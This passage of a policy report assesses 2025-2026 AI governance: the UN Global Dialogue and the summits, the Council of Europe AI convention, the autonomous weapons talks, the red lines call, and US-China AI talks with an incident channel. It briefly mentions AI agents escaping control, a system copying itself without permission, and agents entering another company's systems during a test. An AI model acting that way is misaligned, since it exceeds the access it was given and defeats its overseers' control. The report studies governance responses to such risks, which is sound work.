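The first argument that the two processes compete is that both take up officials' time. In the summer of 2026 the G7 met in mid-June, the Global Dialogue and two other UN forums on digital technology met in the same week of July, and China's AI conference opened in Shanghai a week later. A small country with a few AI specialists can't prepare properly for all of these. In 2027 the Dialogue and the Swiss summit will be seven weeks apart. In 2023 Chatham House noted critics' complaints that Bletchley added another process to a crowded field, and the field has become more crowded since.

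The summits' subjects also overlap more with the UN's than they used to. The Bletchley summit focused on the dangers of the most advanced models, which no UN forum was covering in depth. A summit about access, growth and inclusion covers much the same subjects as the Dialogue, but with fewer countries.

Those who see the processes as complementary point to the design of the Dialogue. The legal scholars write that it gives governments a place to compare their approaches and, where appropriate, make them compatible, without replacing the other forums. The programme in Geneva ended with a plenary on how the various efforts fit together, called "Dialogue of Dialogues", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The civil society coalitions asked for stronger links with the summits, so that the Dialogue's discussions would carry over into them. One speaker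 at the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's, in that it would coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks.

The attendance so far favours this second view. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but took a minor part in Geneva, so the summits involve a major AI power that has little interest in a UN process. The Dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, while 89 had endorsed the New Delhi text. Attending is easier than endorsing, but the difference suggests that the UN reaches governments the summits miss. The two processes also have practical links. South Korea, which hosted the second summit, now co-chairs the Dialogue, and the UN's AI for Good summit will run alongside the Swiss meeting, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. If governments reach common understandings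 in New York in May, the Swiss hosts will have seven weeks to decide whether to build on them or start again with their own declaration.

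## Binding treaties on human rights, autonomous weapons and red lines

The Global Dialogue is only a forum for governments to talk. Three other efforts sought binding rules for states, each with a deadline. The Council of Europe set out to write a treaty on AI and human rights. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In September 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a worldwide agreement on things AI must never do, to be reached by the end of 2026. Only the Council of Europe has produced a treaty, and it does not yet bind anyone.

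### How the Council of Europe wrote its convention

The Council of Europe has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 it set up a committee to examine whether an AI treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, told the second committee to draft a convention of general principles that would apply across all sectors. It asked for a text based on the organisation's human rights standards and "conducive to innovation", according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which quotes the instruction.

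The negotiators missed what seems to have been a November 2023 deadline for the draft. A December draft, which Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces, still has rival wordings in square brackets, even on whether to speak of a "right to" privacy. The negotiators finished in March 2024, and the ministers adopted the text on 17 May.

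The European Union and 11 states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico, took part in the negotiations, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. China did not take part, and the organisation had expelled Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine.

The convention requires each party to have measures that protect dignity, equality and privacy when AI is used and hold somebody accountable for harm. Where a system significantly affects human rights, those affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and they must have an authority to complain to. Governments must assess risks throughout a system's life. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, but the convention does not ban any itself.

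A government may be able to meet these duties without passing a new law. Most of the articles require it to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report confirms that existing legislation can be enough. Administrative guidance can count too.

Enforcement is mostly national. Each party chooses its own oversight body, which must be independent and have the powers it needs. The party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A party can leave at three to four months' notice.

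### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention gained ten signatories, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, on the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The European Union was the first to ratify, more than 20 months later, on 15 May 2026, and no other signatory had done so by 23 October, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

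At least three of the five necessary ratifications must come from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once both requirements are met, three months must pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

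Of the 21 signatories, 15 are members of the Council of Europe. The others are the European Union, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed individually. Unless one does, the three required ratifications from Council of Europe members will have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Six of the non-member states that helped write the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it.

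The delay also keeps countries that did not negotiate the convention from joining it. They are allowed to join (Council of Europe note, 2025), but the Council of Europe can invite them only once the convention is in force, and every party must agree to the invitation (Council of Europe treaty text, 2024). A government in Africa or South-East Asia that wanted to join today would have to wait for four more ratifications.

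### Companies, national security and the critics

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that choice at any time.

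Under Article 3, a party also "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover defence at all, or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The European Commission's proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, describes national security activities as excluded, which is slightly too strong, because a government may still choose to apply the convention to them.

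Critics thought these provisions would leave the convention with little content. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, drawn from national parliaments, had to give an opinion before the ministers could adopt the text. It approved the opinion unanimously and warned that weak coverage of the private sector would be a significant loophole, since companies develop many AI systems, according to Digital Watch. It urged every member state to apply the convention fully to companies and wanted to allow security and defence exemptions only under certain conditions. A legal analysis later published by Cambridge University Press examined the available negotiating documents and found that the drafters had weakened the protections during the negotiations.

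The Assembly did not think the loophole had to be permanent. The responsible committee, in a report by its rapporteur, Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, expected reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference of the Parties to bring improvements over time.

The drafters answer in the explanatory report that the parties' legal systems and uses of AI differ so much that governments need some freedom in how they carry out their duties. They add that the convention was meant to apply states' existing human rights obligations to a new technology, not to create new rights, and that those obligations remain in force whatever the convention leaves out. The Commission notes that the exclusion of defence follows from the Council of Europe's Statute. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* adds a political explanation. The text had to satisfy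 all 46 members, with the United States, Canada and Japan as influential observers, and the duties of private companies were among the most divisive questions.

Only three parties or signatories have made declarations about companies so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". Two of the three have therefore taken the stricter option, which is better than the critics feared. But the European Union passed the AI Act before it signed the convention, so the convention adds little for companies operating there. The United States' choice matters more because most of the leading developers are based there. It signed without a declaration and would have to make one if it ratified.

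The critics were right about defence. It is too early to tell whether they were right about companies, because no party's first report can be due before February 2029.

### Autonomous weapons: the deadline that moved

The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons did not say when they expected a ban, but they forecast that such weapons would be feasible within years rather than decades. That forecast has fared much better than their call for a ban. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield.

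Diplomats in Geneva had meanwhile begun discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, which state that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. In 2023 the parties asked their expert group to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be a treaty.

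UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to move faster. In July 2023 he called on them to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the law of war, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, joined him in a public appeal that October.

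In 2023 the goal had been to finish a treaty in 2026, but by the summer of 2026 that was no longer realistic, and the goal had become to start negotiations. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), published in June, the ICRC presented the review conference in November as a chance "to launch negotiations". The UN and the ICRC appealed again for binding rules in August, as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

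The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 166 to three, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both, but in late 2025 it joined Russia in voting against the next one. In these resolutions, the Assembly requested reports and consultations but did not open treaty negotiations, and it has no authority over the talks in Geneva.

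### Five days in Geneva

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Most objections are dealt with before that point, because the other states would rather have a weaker text than none and will usually soften a sentence they know a state dislikes. That state can then object to the next sentence, without having to persuade anyone and with little reason to hurry.

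The review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They argued that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said existing law was sufficient and raised procedural objections.

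Halfway through the week, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST makes the weaker claim that the same 98 states either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Either way, they were a large majority.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed text changed over the week. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year.

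| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | To negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | To negotiate a protocol, then an instrument that would presumably be a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
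| Saturday, about 2:00 | To negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2 a.m. the majority had already given up the promise of a treaty. Russia still refused to agree, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both phrases had been removed. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

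Løvold is not a neutral source, because he thinks the convention has failed and governments should look elsewhere for a treaty. Parts of his account also rest on what delegates told one another outside closed meetings. But JURIST's report matches his on the outcome and on the part Russia and the United States played in it.

### What the new mandate allows

The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Governments will decide its legal status only after the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 letter, called the result an empty agreement.

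The Swiss view has some merit, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself rather than elements of one, and it has an end date. But a state that opposes a treaty can still block the draft in the expert group, and can block the binding form afterwards. The United States and Russia would have to change their positions for this process to produce a protocol, which would probably not happen before late 2028.

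Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the convention, where no opponent would have a veto. Governments used this approach to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty.

### The call for red lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Ressa and Bengio now co-chair the UN's scientific panel.

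A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that would be forbidden everywhere. The signatories asked governments to agree on a set of red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with strong enforcement. They left the list to governments, but the organisers suggested that forbidden uses might include mass surveillance or giving AI control over nuclear weapons, and that forbidden behaviours might include a system copying itself without human permission.

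Leaving the list open made it easier for people with different worries to sign. It also left most of the work to governments, which had 15 months to do it. The Council of Europe's negotiators needed about two years to agree on a text, even though they were mostly from friendly countries and were writing general principles rather than bans.

With less than four weeks to go, governments have no such agreement. The nearest equivalents are narrower or older than the call. In November 2024, the United States and China stated that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, but only within the EU. The Council of Europe convention would oblige each party to consider bans, but would not require parties to ban the same things. The New Delhi Declaration and the Global Dialogue's summary,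 both from after the call, contain no binding prohibitions.

Some European politicians now want to go further. On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in European institutions that also calls for an international agreement on technologies affecting global security (*MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Later that month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI now that the American midterm elections were over. Tegmark's institute, which publishes the newsletter, has campaigned for such agreements. The resolution adds another call for an agreement, but talks have not begun and so cannot meet the 31 December deadline.

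### Scores for the three treaties

The Committee of Ministers asked its negotiators to draft a binding convention, to which the European Union and interested states outside Europe could contribute. The table covers that request, three requests on autonomous weapons and the call for red lines. A dash again means the statement set no requirement.

| Expectation | Kind | Form | Membership | Powers | Date | Total |
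|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an AI convention by November 2023 (Committee of Ministers) | Target date | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 3½ out of 4 |
| A ban on offensive autonomous weapons (open letter, 2015) | Call | ½ | – | 0 | – | ½ out of 2 |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 (Guterres, 2023) | Target date | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 out of 3 |
| A start to negotiations in November 2026 (ICRC, 2026) | Call | ½ | – | ½ | 1 | 2 out of 3 |
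| Enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 (Global Call, 2025) | Target date | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 out of 4 |

The convention gets full marks for form and powers because the ministers asked only for a text. If the test were a treaty that binds states today, the convention would lose marks for form, powers and date. It gets half a mark for date, assuming the deadline was November 2023, which the negotiators missed by about four months.

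The open letter gets half a mark for the guiding principles of 2019, which are voluntary, whereas the signatories wanted a ban. Guterres gets no credit for the same principles because they were four years old when he spoke. The ICRC's call did better than the ICRC's own reaction suggests, since the conference started a drafting process on time. Someone who thinks "elaborate" just means more discussion could reasonably lower the mark for powers to 0. The zeros for Guterres and the Global Call are provisional until 31 December, but they are very unlikely to change.

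None of these five statements predicted success. The doubters were not much more precise. Four days before the review conference, Travers (2026) asked in the headline of *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be "another missed opportunity". She turned out to have reason to ask, but her question cannot be scored as a prediction. The Parliamentary Assembly expected peer pressure to strengthen the convention but gave no date, so its expectation cannot be scored either.

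### Why Strasbourg reached a treaty and Geneva did not

The consensus rule is part of the explanation. Russia could not have stripped the text overnight in Geneva if the majority had been able to vote. Negotiators at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg also sought consensus, but its ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority. A government that held out for too much risked being outvoted, so it had a reason to settle.

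But consensus does not always prevent a treaty, because a state has to care enough about a weapon to use its veto. States agreed by consensus to all five protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already in use, and the states that object most to a ban have large armed forces and want to keep the option of using them.

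The two sets of talks also had different members. Russia had left the Council of Europe by the time drafting began, and China had never belonged to it. The United States took part as an observer, and the text reflects compromises with it and others, especially in the article on companies. In Geneva, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could neither exclude Russia nor outvote it.

The subject of a treaty matters at least as much. The Strasbourg negotiators excluded defence from the convention and let states choose whether to apply it to national security. This left out autonomous weapons, the whole subject of the Geneva talks, and removed the reason a military power might have refused to sign. Many governments thought they already met the remaining duties. The view that existing law was largely adequate made the Strasbourg treaty easier to accept, because signing would require few changes,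 whereas Russia used much the same view in Geneva to argue against having a treaty at all.

The contrast is also smaller than it looks. Signing a convention commits a state to little, and 20 of the 21 signatories of this one have so far only signed. In December 2026 no state is legally bound by a treaty on AI from either city. If the supporters of a weapons treaty leave Geneva and negotiate among themselves, they will probably have a text to sign much sooner, as the Council of Europe did. But their treaty would have a similar weakness, because the states whose weapons worry them most would be free to stay out.

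## Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have started talks on AI twice, in 2024 and in 2026. The first attempt ended after one meeting. The talks have only two parties, whereas 128 states had a veto in the Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the companies that build the most capable models are based in the United States and China, and each country sees the other as its main competitor.

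### From a commission's proposal to the Woodside summit

The US National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. The commission proposed regular high-level talks with China on emerging technologies, including AI, in which officials could look for areas of cooperation and raise complaints about particular uses. It also wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press China and Russia to do the same. It set no deadline for China to agree to either proposal and did not estimate how likely China was to do so.

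Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. Four days earlier, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the two leaders were set to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge at Woodside.

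### One meeting in Geneva

The talks began six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials had kept expectations low, telling reporters that their government's policies were not up for negotiation, but the Chinese side wanted to discuss the export controls that keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without holding a second.

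In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists whose priority was to get the export controls lifted. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the two sides expected to have different conversations. He is writing with hindsight, and his account comes from the American side of the debate, but it explains why a meeting that both governments wanted led nowhere.

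### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi themselves reached the only substantive agreement of the Biden years. At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation was the first such joint statement by the two countries, and it matched the commission's 2021 request, except that Russia took no part.

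The statement is a sentence in two press releases that neither defines human control nor provides a way to check compliance. It covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the software that might shape that decision. Under the statement's plain wording, a president who orders a launch because an AI system has mistaken a radar signal for a missile is still in control. The promise also changed very little for the United States, because American policy already required a human in such decisions.

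Even so, the statement set a useful precedent because Chinese officials had accepted a narrow limit on military AI while the dispute over chips continued. The Geneva channel had been inactive for six months and should not be credited with this result.

### The lapse in 2025 and the Beijing summit

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and did not resume the Geneva talks that year. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China seemed more interested in talking. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, Xi listed AI as a possible area for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025).

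By May 2026, when Trump was about to visit Beijing, the case for talks had become easier to make in Washington. New American models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of AI-driven attacks on banks. The day before the leaders met, Singer argued that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities and that China was taking extreme risks more seriously than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had run tests for such risks, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results resembled those from his company's tests.

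Singer wanted narrow talks, starting with how to test models. He thought the two sides could compare ways of organising red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive information, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He rejected any exchange of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises, and he thought a grand bargain to end the AI competition was unrealistic. He wrote, "There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," but he considered 2026 much better than 2024.

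In Beijing, the leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also chartered two permanent bodies on trade and investment, but did not formally establish a dialogue on AI until September. Assessments at the time differed mainly in tone. Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising, while the introduction to DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation.

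### New York and Washington, September 2026

The second set of talks began within trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss economic matters, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November, and that he mentioned an emergency line and agents that escape control.

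China's commerce ministry called the New York session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic consultations. Global Times' headline, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), omits the mechanism, so a reader could conclude that officials had never discussed AI before. Sing Tao Daily more accurately wrote in its headline that the two countries would "restart" their dialogue.

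Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American wording on AI, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the Chinese wording.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
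|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The two texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese ministry continued to use "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not just for the systems it usually refers to, which may not exist yet, so both texts probably describe a channel covering the same systems.

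The deadlines also differ slightly. An exchange in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one, while an exchange in November would satisfy both. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York session as the first. On 8 October, however, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, advised the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

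Each government described what it had agreed on AI in only three sentences. Neither gave the rank of the officials who would take part or how often they would meet, and neither accepted any limit on what its companies may build or release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

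The two governments also disagreed, within days, about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. On 28 September a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the dialogue was worth continuing but that the UN was the main channel for governing AI worldwide (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in October and proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). As in 2024, the two governments want different things from the talks. American officials want to manage a few dangers bilaterally, while Chinese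 officials want a part in writing global rules.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported his plan for a direct channel to warn of serious incidents.

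Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

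If Bessent's account is right, the leaders extended the 2024 nuclear statement to major military operations of every kind. But the evidence is weaker than it was in 2024, when both governments published the same point. So far only one official has reported the new understanding, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military decisions. Xi's remark about human control fits what Bessent described, but it would also fit a much vaguer conversation. Bessent didn't define "major" or "involved", and because armies already use autonomous weapons, what the understanding covers depends heavily on both words.

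It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due that month. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in his CNBC remarks, described a session with delegations and an agenda. A photo caption with an article by Abiri (2026) in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November gave November as the date of the next dialogue, without indicating whether it had taken place. Governments sometimes hold these meetings quietly, so their silence does not prove that they missed the deadline. They could also count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the Shenzhen summit.

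Bessent had expected the two sides to compare testing methods, but there is no sign that they did in either Xinhua's account or his own remarks. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and a joint text from that meeting could settle what they agreed on military AI.

The dispute over chips didn't stop the talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the arguments over chips and export controls unresolved. The analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the détente.

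In 2026 the same officials handle tariffs and AI, so the AI talks have powerful sponsors and are regularly scheduled. But either side can also more easily withhold the talks as leverage in a trade dispute. Foreign ministries or safety institutes might have less influence over their leaders, but they would also have less to bargain with.

### The case for the incident channel

The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether the United States had ordered an attack, a criminal had misused a model, or the agents had acted against their developer's wishes. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that agents can enter another company's systems during a test. A message from Washington would give Chinese officials a reason to wait before retaliating,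 although it would not prove that the intrusion was accidental.

Singer also says that misusing a model can help cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it, and that neither government can contain that danger alone. If one country warned the other about a model's weakness, the warning could help the other check its own systems. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but valued the working groups it created because they could keep disputes from escalating.

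Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that incident reports also have a longer-term benefit. It says governments need these reports to build up a record of cases, without which they cannot learn how the risks are changing and so cannot control them.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but that agreement did not require either of them to report anything. They first promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The comparison supports the channel because it shows that a line with few rules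 can come before a real duty to notify, although in that case the duty came eight years later.

### The case that it is thin

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, a gap that Berkowitz and Stan both noticed in September. The term could cover a jailbroken chatbot, a stolen model and an agent that copies itself to a foreign server, or only the last of these. Each government can decide after the event, when it has the strongest reasons to choose a narrow definition.

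The published texts do not oblige either side to notify the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent said each country should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. The article adds that no public statement specifies who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government that reports an accident reveals a weakness to its main competitor and may embarrass one of its own companies, so a voluntary channel is likely to miss the incidents that matter most.

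The Chinese side seems to agree that the work is unfinished. A person involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up the specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian's list of open questions includes which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what should happen if a country fails to report. It also argues that the two countries first need a shared definition of a major risk. The list closely matches the American criticisms, which is mildly encouraging, but the public still has no answers to these questions.

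However AI incidents are defined, a channel for reporting them would also fail if one side did not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, China declined an American request for a call between the two defence ministers. A channel for AI incidents would face its hardest test during such a crisis. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two armed forces agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the military arrangements were also incomplete.

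On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger case about what exists today. The two governments have agreed to create a channel, but it's not clear that anyone could use it yet. The case for the channel rests mostly on what it could become. A published threshold, a named office on each side and a time limit for the first message would change that assessment, and none would require either country to slow its AI research.

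### The marks for starting, continuing and committing

As with the summits, the separate outcomes have very different records.

| Question | Talks agreed in 2023 | Talks agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did they start? | Yes, in Geneva in May 2024 | Yes, in New York in September 2026 |
| Did they continue? | No | Unclear: the exchange due in November is unconfirmed |
| Did they produce commitments? | No, but the leaders issued the nuclear statement | An agreement to create an incident channel; Bessent also reports one on military decisions |

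The next table applies the four tests to particular expectations. It counts only the AI part of the commission's proposed dialogue.

| Expectation | Question | Form | Membership | Powers | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue (commission, 2021; call) | Start | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 out of 2 |
| A regular dialogue (commission, 2021; call) | Continue | ½ | 1 | – | – | 1½ out of 2 |
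| Statements by China and Russia on nuclear decisions (commission, 2021; call) | Commit | 1 | ½ | – | – | 1½ out of 2 |
| A pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control (South China Morning Post, November 2023; prediction) | Commit | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 2 out of 4 |
| Talks on extreme risks and testing, from May 2026 (Singer; call) | Start | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 out of 4 |
| A further exchange by or in November 2026 (both governments; target date) | Continue | Open | Open | – | Open | Open |

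The South China Morning Post's report predicted more than happened. It gets half marks because the leaders' 2024 nuclear statement covered one of its two subjects, in weaker terms. It gets 0 for date because the leaders made that statement a year and a day after the Woodside meeting, and the method allows only a year.

Singer's call gets half a mark for date because officials met in September, four months after he wanted talks to begin. It also gets half a mark for powers, because the two governments have agreed to discuss risks in general but neither has reported discussing testing. This second score is more debatable, since the call would deserve a full mark for powers if they discussed testing in private.

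The last row remains open after its deadline because the outcome is unknown. It would get full marks on all three tests if the leaders' meeting counts as the exchange. If a separate session of officials is required, the row cannot be scored until either government confirms or denies that one took place.

Predictions about whether the Trump administration would open talks are much harder to score, because commentators tended to write about whether it should. Singer correctly predicted that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, but he wrote a day before the leaders met, when the agenda was already known. His judgement that a grand bargain was unrealistic has held so far, but he set no deadline for it. He also mentions former American officials who were sceptical of dialogue, but he doesn't name them or date their remarks, so readers cannot check whether they expected no talks or only useless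 ones. Fudan University's "promising" and DigiChina's "uncertain promise" would both have been consistent with almost any outcome.

That ambiguity matters because only one of the two sceptical predictions has failed. Anyone who said in 2025 that Trump's officials would never discuss AI risks with China was proved wrong within two years. But at least two rounds of talks, spread over two presidencies, have so far produced no binding commitments, as the other sceptics predicted.

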